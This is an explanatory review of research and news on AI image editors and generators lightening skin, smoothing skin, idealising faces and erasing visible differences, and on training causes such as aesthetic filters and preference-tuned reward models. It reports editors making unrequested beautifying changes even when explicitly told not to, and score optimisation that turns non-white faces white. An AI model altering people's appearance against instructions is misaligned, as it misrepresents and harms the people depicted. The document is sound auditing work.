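Ilyosbekov's study of cosmetic surgery previews is the closest thing to a test of today's commercial editors that measures colour. For the facelift-style request, the median colour difference (Delta E) in the jaw and neck was 3.8 for Nano Banana 2.1, and between 5.0 and 6.8 for Seedream 5.0 Pro and the two versions of GPT Image 2.6. The part of the face that should have stayed the same changed nearly as much, by very roughly 2 to 6 points based on the shares Ilyosbekov reports. That is often enough for people to see, even though every prompt included an instruction to keep skin tone identical.

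But these numbers do not show whether the skin became lighter or darker, and eight computer-generated faces are too few to compare people with light and dark skin.

Colour shifts can be measured on a large scale. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* compares light and dark skin across almost 70,000 photos. On photos that needed no correction, light skin shifted 2.4 points toward green and dark skin shifted 0.9 points toward magenta. A human rater would find a difference that small hard to spot, and an overall average would have partly hidden it because the two shifts went in opposite directions. However, these networks do not follow written instructions, and the shift is in hue, so the result does not show whether image editors lighten skin.

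Other studies of bias in image models measure skin tone only in pictures generated from scratch. One is *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, which covers a Google and an OpenAI model. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), an earlier project by several of the portrait audit's researchers, is more relevant because it tests both generators and editors. The team asked five open models for pictures of people in twelve occupations without mentioning gender or skin tone, and light skin dominated in most occupations.

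For the editing part, they told the models to make a picture represent, for example, a traditional wedding in Nigeria, and repeated the instruction five times, each time on the previous result. Human ratings of the pictures fell by an average of 44%, while CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches its description, rose slightly. They did not measure skin tone in these edits, but the result suggests why lightening could go unnoticed during development, since a score that rises while human ratings fall that much would probably not detect lighter skin.

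A weaker hint comes from researchers who use editors to produce data. *IrisMix* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a make-up tool, used the open-weight editor FLUX.2-klein to remove elaborate make-up from more than 13,000 synthetic portraits. The team dropped image pairs that failed a check on skin tone, so they evidently did not assume the editor would preserve it. But the check does not show how often the colour changed or in which direction, and removing foundation may legitimately reveal skin of a different colour.

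Part of the missing audit would require no new edits. Nair and colleagues have released their million images, which include the output of three closed services and, for half of the source photos, a label for light or dark skin. Anyone could measure the lightness (L*) of the cheeks before and after each edit. Many of the instructions ask only for a hat or a pair of glasses, so the lighting should stay the same, and a consistent rise in L* would be hard to attribute to it. The models are no longer the newest, but an answer for them would still be far better than none.

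### Complaints and press tests

Complaints about AI lightening people's skin have continued since Rona Wang's headshot. Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model, is taking his former employer, the menswear retailer Peter Jackson, to court, alleging that it used AI to "whitewash" him in advertisements (Caldwell, 2026; Michelle, 2026).

Wang also described paler skin and lighter eyes in 2023. The similarity is suggestive, but the case is evidence of a default only if the company's staff did not ask for the change. An AI editor might have lightened Emeghebo's skin while changing his suit, or someone might have told it to. If the allegation is true, the harm to him is much the same either way.

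Complaints are also a poor guide to how often editors lighten skin. People complain when the change is dramatic and they have the original to compare it with. The slight lightening that makes up most of an average like 3.2 would rarely prompt a letter to a newspaper, and people who like the result have no reason to complain. A handful of cases in three years could therefore mean that the effect is rare or that it is very common.

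Journalists could test the tools themselves, as BBC Wales did for a related problem in October 2026. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes how Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI-edited photo from her workplace had smoothed away the signs of it. BBC Wales then tried several AI tools, and some removed visible differences from pictures. Much the same method would work for skin tone. A newsroom would need a few dozen volunteers with a wide range of skin tones, a plain grey wall, and an instruction to remove some object from the picture.

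## Do they also smooth skin, reshape faces and remove marks?

Commercial editors smooth skin without being asked, and in one 2026 test they did so even when told not to. There is less evidence that they reshape faces or remove scars and other marks, and most of it comes from single cases. Image generators, which make pictures from text alone, tend to produce faces that viewers find more attractive than real ones. That makes all three changes more likely when the same kind of model redraws a face from a photograph.

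### Editors told not to beautify

In his study of cosmetic surgery previews, Ilyosbekov wrote his prompts to prevent the smoother skin, brighter teeth and larger eyes he had noticed. Every request for a new jawline or nose asked for the same person with natural skin texture and listed things to avoid, including "beauty filter, skin smoothing, airbrushing, wrinkle removal". In one example, GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, the higher-quality of the model's two versions, still smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes when the request was about the jaw and neck.

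Ilyosbekov lined up each edited picture with its original and measured the colour difference (Delta E) in the upper face, which the prompts were meant to leave unchanged. The median was 3.14, nearly half the 6.6 measured in the area he had asked the editors to change.

He made this comparison pixel by pixel, which suits a study of smoothing because a vanished wrinkle adds to the total even if the average skin colour stays the same. But the total also rises if an eyebrow moves by a pixel or two, or if fine detail is lost when the editor compresses the photo, and we can't separate these causes using the total alone.

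The table gives a rough estimate of how much each editor changed the upper face, calculated from the change in the requested region and that region's share of the total change. It also gives a face-recognition model's score for how closely the edited face matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Editor | Upper-face change, jaw and neck request | Upper-face change, nose request | Match, jaw and neck request | Match, nose request |
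|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 4.2 | 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| FLUX 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Four of the editors changed the upper face by 3 to 4 points whichever request they received. Spillover from the requested edit alone should have varied more with the request, so the changes look more like something these editors do to any face they redraw. FLUX 3 is the exception, but on the jaw request that is only because it returned near-copies of the input.

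However, both requests came from cosmetic surgery, and a model may associate a firmer jaw with a younger face overall. Repeating the measurement after a request to change someone's shirt would be a better test.

The match scores are harder to interpret, since a new nose makes a face less recognisable even if the editor does exactly what it was asked. Of the 151 pictures Ilyosbekov scored, eight fell below 0.6, his rough reference line for a good match, and all eight were nose edits by GPT Image 2.6. In some of them, he had pasted the original photo back around the edited region, so the nose alone could account for a low score.

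The study is small. It used fifteen faces based on eight invented people, and each editor produced one picture per face and request, so the variation between runs is unknown. Ilyosbekov made the starting pictures by asking GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, one of the editors tested, to add a sagging jaw or an unusual nose, so that editor was partly editing its own output. The faces had several skin tones, but he did not record them, so he could not compare groups. He also never ran the same requests without the prohibitions, so it is unclear how much they reduced the beautification, if at all.

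"Generic beautification" is Ilyosbekov's own description of what he saw, and nobody rated the pictures. The colour measurements support him on smoothing only to the extent that they show a change in the forehead. They give almost no support on larger eyes, because a change of colour cannot show that a feature grew. His software already locates 478 points on each face to mark out the regions. A later study could use those points to measure reshaping by comparing the width of the eyes, nose and jaw before and after an edit.

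### Everyday requests

Researchers who test for beautification choose the instructions, and their choices may encourage it. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), published by Adobe's research division, used real requests instead. Its dataset contains about 83,000 requests that users posted over twelve years to a Reddit community where skilled editors alter photos for others, along with 305,000 edits that those editors made in reply.

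Human raters judged that the best AI editors, which then included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could fulfil only about a third of the requests. The editors did worse on precise requests than on open-ended ones, often failed to preserve the identity of people and animals, and frequently made "non-requested touch-ups".

This supports Ilyosbekov's finding, because the requests were ordinary and the team was not studying beauty. It also means that editors are weakest at edits where users most clearly want their faces unchanged, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo. But a touch-up can also be a tidier background, so the finding is about unrequested changes in general, not only changes to faces. The editors date from spring 2025, so Ilyosbekov's results are a better guide to current ones.

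Taesiri and colleagues found that AI judges such as OpenAI's o1 did not agree with human judges and may favour AI edits over edits made by people. A developer who relied on such a judge could therefore miss skin smoothing or count it as an improvement.

### Marks removed unasked, and marks removed on request

Rhiannon Morgan, from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, which makes her skin grow too fast, so it blisters easily and she has trouble moving her joints. According to Tech Times UK, an altered photo of her in a workplace newsletter showed smooth skin, without the redness or the hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange images for the newsletter, not to change anyone's looks.

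In an earlier BBC News profile, *Rare skin condition leads to stares and comments from strangers*, Morgan said she spends roughly five hours a day caring for her skin, and that people have asked whether she was burned in a house fire. An editor that removes her condition along with her pimples also removes much of her life from the picture. She told reporters that AI could "in literally seconds" wipe out the hospital appointments and bullying she had been through.

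The design platform Canva said it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into the case. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Canva's statement may be true and still not explain the photo, because a generative model can change a face without a retouching step. If a tool rearranged the page by generating it again, it would have redrawn Morgan too, and a model trained on few images of people with her condition would probably draw more typical skin. A colleague may also have used a different tool or asked for a tidier picture. The case is therefore weak evidence about any particular product, although it is good evidence that Morgan was harmed.

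She noticed the change at once, as most people with a visible difference would. Smaller changes may be harder to notice. In a Marie Claire UK article about the writer's own altered face, one interviewee argues that automatic edits are more persuasive than filters because users may not notice them. That is plausible, but it is the interviewee's opinion. An experiment could test it by giving people subtly altered photos of themselves and asking whether anything had changed.

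BBC Wales journalists gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and told each one to "make this person normal". At first, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences, while Claude and Meta AI refused and commented on identity and representation. Gemini then refused to edit a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok edited it as instructed.

This was a request, though a vague one. Someone who sends a photo of a scarred face with that instruction has already decided that the scar is the problem. The three tools left clothing and hair unchanged, so they evidently applied "normal" only to the scar or skin condition. The edits reveal something about the associations the models have learned, and the refusals reveal something about company policy, but neither shows what the tools would do to the same face if a user asked for a new background.

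Someone also requested the edit to Katie Piper's photograph. Piper, a British television presenter, has had hundreds of operations since an acid attack in 2008. In July 2026, a user uploaded her photograph to Grok and asked it to "fix her face", Tech Times UK reports. The user seems to have deleted the post after a backlash, but Piper had taken a screenshot, according to PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (2026). The user insulted her, and Grok produced the picture. In Morgan's case, as far as anyone has reported, no one wanted the change.

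Tech Times UK cites an estimate by the charity Changing Faces that roughly five million British people live with a scar, birthmark, skin condition or other visible difference, so many people could volunteer for an audit of mark removal. Counting marks before and after an edit is easier than measuring skin tone, because a change in lighting can alter how dark skin looks but seldom hides a birthmark.

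### Are generated faces idealised in general?

GPT Image, Nano Banana and FLUX.2 can all generate pictures from text alone as well as edit photos. When a source photo leaves a detail unclear, the model has to fill it in from what it has learned about faces, so the people it draws without a photo are a hint about which way its edits would drift.

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They gave 27 image generators, released between 2022 and 2026, the same plain requests for a person of a given background, sex and occupation, facing the camera. The requests combined fourteen racial, ethnic and national labels with eight jobs, from doctor to construction worker, and never mentioned looks. Some left out one of the three details. The team compared the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real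 people.

Three computer programs scored the faces. Two were trained to predict how attractive people would find a face, one on ratings given in China (SCUT) and the other on ratings of a multi-ethnic collection of faces (MEBeauty). The third, which labels celebrity photos with features such as "attractive", served only as a check. On both main programs, faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly higher than the photographs. The average gap was 1.23 standard deviations with SCUT and 0.94 with MEBeauty, both large.

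How much better generated people look depends heavily on the photographs they are compared with. More than three quarters of the photographs came from FairFace, a collection of everyday portraits that other researchers used to test filters and editors. When the comparison included only photographs from MEBeauty, a collection made for research on beauty, the gap practically disappeared on both programs.

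Alvero and colleagues also made a more demanding comparison, using nearly 15,000 profile photos of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of all generated faces, and 37% of those made from requests for a woman, outscored the typical fashion model.

The team then asked 550 American adults to rate 1,374 of the pictures, cropped to an oval so that hair and clothes could not influence the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher images from selected generators scored than the photographs, first in standard deviations, averaged across the three programs, and then in points on the human scale.

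| Generator | Gap according to the programs | Gap according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Grok Image | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

The programs' measurements suggest that the problem is going away, but the human ratings do not. The gap measured by the programs shrinks with each release from Midjourney and OpenAI and disappears in Google's models. People, however, found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures more attractive than the photographs, and Midjourney's lead over the photographs grew between versions 6 and 8. OpenAI's lead fell slightly, but the drop is within the margin of error.

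The human ratings deserve more weight, because the question is what people see. The programs' scores correlated only moderately with them (0.48 to 0.61), and SCUT, which the team had chosen in advance as its main measure, narrowly missed the accuracy standard they had set. Alvero and colleagues suggest that programs trained on real photos may not detect whatever makes the newest synthetic faces appealing, though they did not test this. The human ratings are also limited, because people rated only a few dozen pictures from each generator. Still, a company that tracked its progress with an automated beauty score could conclude that it had fixed the problem when its users would see no improvement.

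In the human ratings, OpenAI's models idealise faces most and Google's are among the least idealising. Ilyosbekov's match scores have a similar order, with GPT Image changing people most and Nano Banana least among the editors that carried out both requests. This may be a coincidence, since the model versions differ and a low match score does not mean a prettier face. But we would expect a similar order if editors make a face more like the faces they generate.

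### Who gets the attractive faces

The generators idealised some groups more than others. Averaged over all generators and scoring programs, faces requested as white scored highest. Every program ranked faces requested as Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. The highest-scoring group varied by program, with white faces first in SCUT and Korean faces first in MEBeauty. Narrower labels often lowered the score. For example, Mexican faces scored below Hispanic or Latino ones, and Indian faces below South Asian ones.

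The scoring programs are themselves somewhat biased toward white faces. On SCUT's scale of 1 to 5, white people scored 0.23 points above Black people in the photographs, but the gap was 0.61 points among the generated faces. The other two programs also showed a larger gap in generated faces than in real ones. A fixed bias in the programs would have affected both sets equally, so it would not explain the larger gap. But as Alvero and colleagues acknowledge, the programs may raise a Black face's score less than a white face's for the same improvements.

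Skin tone explains little of the difference. Adjusting for skin lightness, apparent age, fullness of the face and blur reduced SCUT's gap between white and Black faces only from 0.61 to 0.58, and did not reduce MEBeauty's at all. After adjustment for 38 more features, such as make-up and hair, 77% of the SCUT gap and 99% of the MEBeauty gap remained. An audit of image editors that checked only skin tone could therefore miss a good part of any unequal treatment, because an editor that kept everyone's colour exactly might still refine some people's features more than others'.

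Black Forest Labs' three FLUX.2 models had the widest gaps between white and Black faces on SCUT. FLUX.2-dev also made people's race ambiguous more often than any other editor in Seo and colleagues' audit. One match between two studies is weak evidence that a generator's gaps predict how its editing version treats people, but the link would be worth checking.

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, asked image generators for unattractive people as well as attractive ones. They wrote 1,496 prompts that described men, women and non-binary people in flattering, neutral or unflattering terms, and had language models expand them into longer descriptions. Two open-weight generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, turned these into 5,984 pictures. Women and non-binary people who often used social media rated 1,200 of them.

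Of the pictures, 86.5% showed people with lighter skin, and raters placed 74% in a younger age group. The prompts were balanced between flattering and unflattering terms, so words such as "beautiful" evidently don't fully explain the youth and light skin. However, the skin-tone figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, and these prompts describe people's looks, which ordinary instructions to an editor seldom do. Prompts with features that people tend to call ugly, such as "a wide nose", more often produced sexualised pictures. A generator may therefore distort the whole person instead of smoothing away an unwelcome feature.

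### How idealised faces affect real people

Beautified portraits matter more to other people if they change how those people are judged. Alvero and colleagues tested whether attractive AI faces have this effect. They asked 570 American adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job, using a photo and written qualifications for each applicant. Everyone first rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each participant was.

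The participants then split into three groups. All of them rated the same twelve real applicants, mixed in with eight profiles that differed between the groups. In those eight profiles, one group saw ordinary photos of real people, another saw the same photos lightly retouched, and the third saw AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive (5.75 out of 7, against 2.99 for the ordinary photos).

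The participants who had seen the AI faces judged the real applicants more harshly. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the applicants, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photos. They also rated the applicants about 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on scales of 1 to 7. The retouched photos had no such effect, and the group that saw them would have interviewed 78.2%.

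These effects are small, but the team had registered the main analyses in advance, and a drop of five percentage points would matter to an applicant. The cause is less clear. Ordinary people may look worse after very attractive ones, but if that contrast were the only cause, the effect might have grown as participants saw more AI faces, or been strongest for an applicant shown right after one. The team found neither. The AI faces also differed from the real ones in ethnic mix and general polish, and earlier raters had recognised the same eight pictures as AI-generated about 79% of the time. Some participants may have become suspicious of all the photos, though they trusted applicants with AI faces slightly more than those with ordinary photos.

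A fair comparison of retouching and AI generation would need retouched and generated faces that people found equally attractive. The retouching here was deliberately mild. It copied the one-tap setting of Facetune, a popular photo app, which smooths and brightens skin but does not change the shape of the face. The AI faces were among the most attractive in the study. The results therefore don't show that retouching is harmless and AI is not.

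Default beautification probably falls somewhere between the two. An editor that smooths a forehead does about what Facetune did, and the experiment gives no sign that this hurts other applicants. The retouched applicants got about the same ratings as they did with their ordinary photos. An editor that rebuilds the face toward a built-in ideal is closer to the AI condition. If many applicants sent in such headshots, those who sent plain photographs could lose interviews to them, even though no applicant had asked for a more attractive face.

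## What in a model's training could cause these changes?

Seo and colleagues found that three open-weight editors lightened skin without being asked, but did not name a cause. Other researchers have proposed causes at almost every stage of training, from the web pictures a model first learns from to the final tuning on human preferences. The evidence is best for the tuning stage. Almost all of it comes from image generators, but it still matters for editors because developers commonly build an editor by training a generator further, often on examples that another generator made.

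### Web pictures and the words beside them

Generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. If most photos captioned "executive" show light-skinned people, a model will tend to draw light skin when a prompt contains that word. Thong and colleagues tested two generators, and both copied the skin tones of their training photos.

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, a workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested whether generators also associate light skin with money. For each of 210 occupations, they asked three commercial generators for an ID-style portrait of a worker "from a high income family" and another "from a low income family". Each request had a looser version and a stricter one that also specified no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to place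 the 2,515 usable portraits on the Monk Skin Tone scale, where a higher step means darker skin.

| Generator | Average step, high income | Average step, low income | Light skin (steps 1–5), high income | Light skin (steps 1–5), low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.9 | 4.4 | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.5 | 5.1 | 98% | 60% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.3 | 5.1 | 91% | 65% |

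The difference is about a step and a half for the Google and OpenAI models, which is large compared with the variation among portraits made from the same kind of prompt. The stricter wording narrowed the gap in all three generators, but by so little that it could be chance. Some job titles were local, such as "boda boda driver" (an East African motorcycle taxi driver), but they cannot explain the gap because every title appeared with both incomes.

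Maurya and colleagues specified income in every prompt, so their results do not show whether "high income" lightens skin or "low income" darkens it. Balestri's neutral prompts produced average steps between 4.2 and 5.1 from the same Google model, close to Maurya and colleagues' low-income portraits. This hints that the wealthy wording would account for most of the difference. But Balestri measured colour and Maurya and colleagues relied on an AI judge, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.

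The AI judge may also have learned "money whitening" from human descriptions, and so rate someone in an expensive suit as lighter-skinned. On photos with known skin tones, GPT-5 mini did better than the average of 60 human raters, but it was still off by nearly a full step on average. Measuring the colour of the cheeks would show how much of the gap is in the pictures and how much comes from the judge.

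The cause of these changes is still an inference, because Maurya and colleagues did not examine any training data and outsiders cannot see the data these three companies used. The changes could come from web captions, from later tuning, or from the language model that interprets the prompt.

### Filtering by an aesthetic predictor

To remove ugly or useless pictures from their training data, many developers have used an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how good an image looks. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, from a German non-profit that publishes open training data. It runs each picture through CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, and a small network converts those numbers into a score of up to 10. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained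 the earliest versions of its Stable Diffusion generator on pictures selected using the predictor.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, investigated whose taste the score represents. About 60% of the pictures used to train the predictor came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone, and said in a video that he weighted the three collections by his own "subjective taste". He also asked others to improve on it, so it is a little unfair to treat the predictor as a considered statement about beauty, but the problem is that so many people used it as one.

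To see what the filter keeps, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of pictures scoring above and below 6.5. Captions mentioning women appeared above 6.5 more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men appeared less often. They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. Almost all of these were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections.

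Taylor and colleagues did not measure skin tone, so their audit does not show that the filter also removes images of people with dark skin. Captions that mention Asian or African people were more likely to pass than captions that mention Caucasian or European people. They warn that this may only reflect how people write captions, since few note that someone is white.

The filter is a more plausible cause of smoothing. More than half of the pictures that scored above 6.5 came from 25 websites, including several where photographers show or sell their work. Photographers often retouch portraits before publishing them. A model trained mainly on such pictures would have fewer examples of pores and pimples than one trained on family snapshots, and could draw smooth skin by default. This is an inference from the sources of the pictures, because the audit did not examine the faces.

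In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found a change between model versions that fits this idea. They generated 13,200 faces with each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium. Some prompts described a person as attractive or unattractive, and others gave only race and gender. In the older model, faces generated without either label were closer to the "unattractive" ones. In the newer model, women's faces had moved closer to the "attractive" ones, but men's had not on one of the two measures. The newer model's faces also looked younger.

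Doh and colleagues link the shift to stricter selection of training data, but they did not test this, and the two models differ in many other ways. Their suggestion is still worth taking seriously because, according to a review of developers' documentation by three University of Southampton researchers, the larger version of the newer model was not tuned on human preferences. If the same is true of the Medium version, preference tuning, the main rival explanation, is ruled out.

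We don't know how many current editors learned from pictures filtered this way, because developers have become secretive about their data. Stability AI now says only that its model learned from a "wide variety of data".

### How developers tune a model on human preferences

After the main training, many developers train a model further to make pictures that people like. Asking people about every picture would be too slow, so the developers train a reward model to predict what people would say.

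They start by showing people two or more pictures made from the same prompt and recording which one each person prefers. The reward model gives every picture a score $s$, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices. In the usual method, the predicted chance that someone prefers picture A to picture B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}.$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A, but it does not record why. They may like the composition or the face.

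Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bias at the End of the Score* how developers use reward model scores. Developers can discard training pictures that score badly, generate several pictures and keep the highest-scoring one, or compare models. Most commonly, they fine-tune the network, changing it so that its pictures score higher. A small preference in the reward model can then affect every picture the tuned model makes.

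Preference tuning is common but not universal. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image, had some form of preference tuning, and three, including Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext, had none. The researchers could not tell for the other five, which included FLUX.2-dev, one of the editors that lightened skin in Seo and colleagues' audit.

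### Attractive faces get better scores

Mannering and colleagues suspected that people confuse a good picture with a good-looking person. They asked 47 participants to rank 20 sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. They compared only the two photographs, so that flaws in the generated faces could not affect the result.

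Participants tended to give a higher rank to the person they found more attractive, both when asked to judge by "aesthetic preference" and, to a lesser degree, when asked to judge by "image fidelity/quality". The sample is small, and participants rated each face's attractiveness after ranking it, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it highly. But the finding is unsurprising, and it matters because reward models learn from judgments like these.

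The team then checked whether reward models had the same tendency. They used a face-editing network to alter 100 celebrity photographs, changing one of 40 features at a time, such as age, eyebrows or general attractiveness, which produced 16,000 pictures. For each feature, they calculated how closely each reward model's score tracked the strength of the change. Attractiveness ranked first for four of the five reward models and fourth for ImageReward.

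| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Fifth-strongest correlation (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 0.27 |

"Pale skin" was one of the 40 features, but it was not among the top five for any of these models. Mannering and colleagues do not give its correlation, but it cannot be stronger than that of the fifth feature, shown in the last column of the table. For PickScore, it could be as high as 0.51 in either direction. The study gives no evidence that reward models favour pale skin, but it does not rule out a moderate preference. Also, a network that learned "pale" from celebrity photos may mostly make white people paler rather than lighten brown skin.

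The study does provide evidence that scoring could encourage other kinds of beautification. Besides attractiveness, an oval face raised the scores from three models, and a chubby face lowered those from three. An editor that slimmed someone's jaw could therefore earn a higher score.

A correlation does not show that tuning on these scores changes faces, so the team also tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a small model that draws only faces. In both, a program that predicts attractiveness rated the faces higher as training went on. The team then compared 1,000 pictures from the face generator before and after tuning with PickScore, using the same random seeds. The faces became younger and more feminine, and faces that a classifier had labelled non-white often became white.

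This is about the closest the evidence on faces comes to a causal test, because only the tuning changed. It is limited as evidence on skin tone because the classifier judged race, which depends on more than colour, and the generator had no photograph to preserve.

Makers also have a commercial reason to keep such a preference. Public leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes between pairs of pictures. When Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with their participants' choices, attractive AI faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 rating points. When they paired attractive photographs with less attractive AI faces, the photographs led by only about 12. The researchers constructed these match-ups, so the simulation shows only that a company could gain votes by making faces more attractive.

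### When a program pushes the score as high as it will go

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what happens when a program chases a high score and the prompt says nothing about race. They used a method called ReNO. It leaves the generator's network unchanged and adjusts the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which the picture starts, looking for the noise that gives the highest reward $R$ for a prompt $p$:

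$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R(G(\varepsilon, p), p).$$

Here $G$ is the generator. The program makes a picture, works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats these steps 100 times.

The team wanted to start from people of different races, but the generators seldom drew them for a plain prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". So the team first searched for noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from that prompt. They did this for four racial groups, two genders and fifteen occupations, in three fast generators. They classified the faces before and after by using CLIP to find which group each face most resembled in a database of real portraits labelled by self-described race.

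With the reward models ImageReward and Human Preference Score (HPS), more than 80% of the pictures of Black people ended up classified as white. Among all non-white pictures, the figure was 76% for ImageReward and 89% for HPS. The great majority of pictures that began as white stayed white.

Part of this effect may come from the generators. The researchers had to search hard for noise that gave a Black doctor, so almost any disturbance might send the picture back to the generator's usual white doctor. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because what the program optimized also mattered. When it used plain CLIP as the score, only 36% of the non-white pictures turned white, and when it lowered the reward instead of raising it, people mostly kept their race.

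Separate tests of the scores had similar results. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked the pictures of white people highest on average, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest", so the scores were not simply matching white faces to flattering words.

An image editor has the original photo to guide it, and none of this tests one. ReNO has no original photo, so it can replace the doctor with a different doctor if that raises the score. In Seo and colleagues' audit, the judges found that at most 19% of any group's edits made the person's race ambiguous, far below 80%. The ReNO experiment is better evidence of the direction in which a reward model pushes images than of how much an editor would change a photo.

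### Do scorers punish lightened skin?

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Xu took 210 real portraits from FairFace and made the skin lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 points of L*, without changing the other pixels. Four scoring models rated every version with the neutral prompt "a photo". If a model favoured light skin, its scores should rise steadily as the skin got lighter.

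The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and PickScore rated the original image about as high as any altered version, and scores fell whether the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. To check whether the drop was specific to skin, Xu also shifted the lightness of everything except the skin, and scores fell by about as much.

Xu also simulated a developer who makes four versions of a picture and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how this choice changes skin tone, in degrees of ITA, where a positive number means lighter.

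| Scoring model | Lower scores for both lighter and darker skin? | Change in skin tone from keeping the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | Yes | +0.2° (not significant) |
| PickScore | Yes | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | No clear pattern | −1.3° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | No, scores hardly changed | +4.3° |

The two papers conflict much less than their titles suggest. Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, which seems right. Xu found the fidelity preference in LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore but not in HPS and ImageReward, the two models that showed the strong shift toward white faces. Of the four, only HPSv2 significantly favoured lighter skin in the best-of-four test, and the 4.3-degree difference is only one or two points of L* for skin of medium colour.

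The studies also measure different things. Xu changed only the lightness of a face, while Abdel Magid and colleagues compared people who differ in hair, features and colour together. A reward model's scores could be unaffected by lightness and still be higher for faces with European features. Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against measuring skin tone because lighting in generated pictures distorted the estimates. Xu's results support this concern. On 54 computer-generated portraits, LAION-Aesthetics seemed to score darker skin much higher, with a shift of 26 degrees, but the shift vanished on real photographs.

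The word "fidelity" may also be too strong for editing. These scoring models score one picture at a time without access to the original, so they cannot detect that a face used to be darker. Xu must have measured a response to something in the altered picture itself, perhaps skin that no longer matches the light in the rest of the scene. An editor that draws a paler face under consistent lighting would create no such mismatch, so this kind of fidelity preference offers little protection against it. Xu also found that PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, so a developer who tuned an editor on PickScore might reward soft skin without meaning to.

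### What tuning did to a video model

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is the only study here that follows a preference from the human ratings to the tuned model. It studies video generators, which developers usually tune with reward models made for still images. The researchers tuned one video model separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, then used each version to generate clips of a person doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking. Three AI models classified the gender and ethnicity of the person in each clip.

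Tuning changed the gender balance substantially, in the direction of each reward model's scores. In images generated from prompts that named an ethnicity but not a gender, about 90% of the people were men before tuning. Tuning with HPSv2.0, which scored men higher, raised this to about 96%. Tuning with PickScore and HPSv2.1, which scored women slightly higher, lowered it to about 69% and 61%, respectively.

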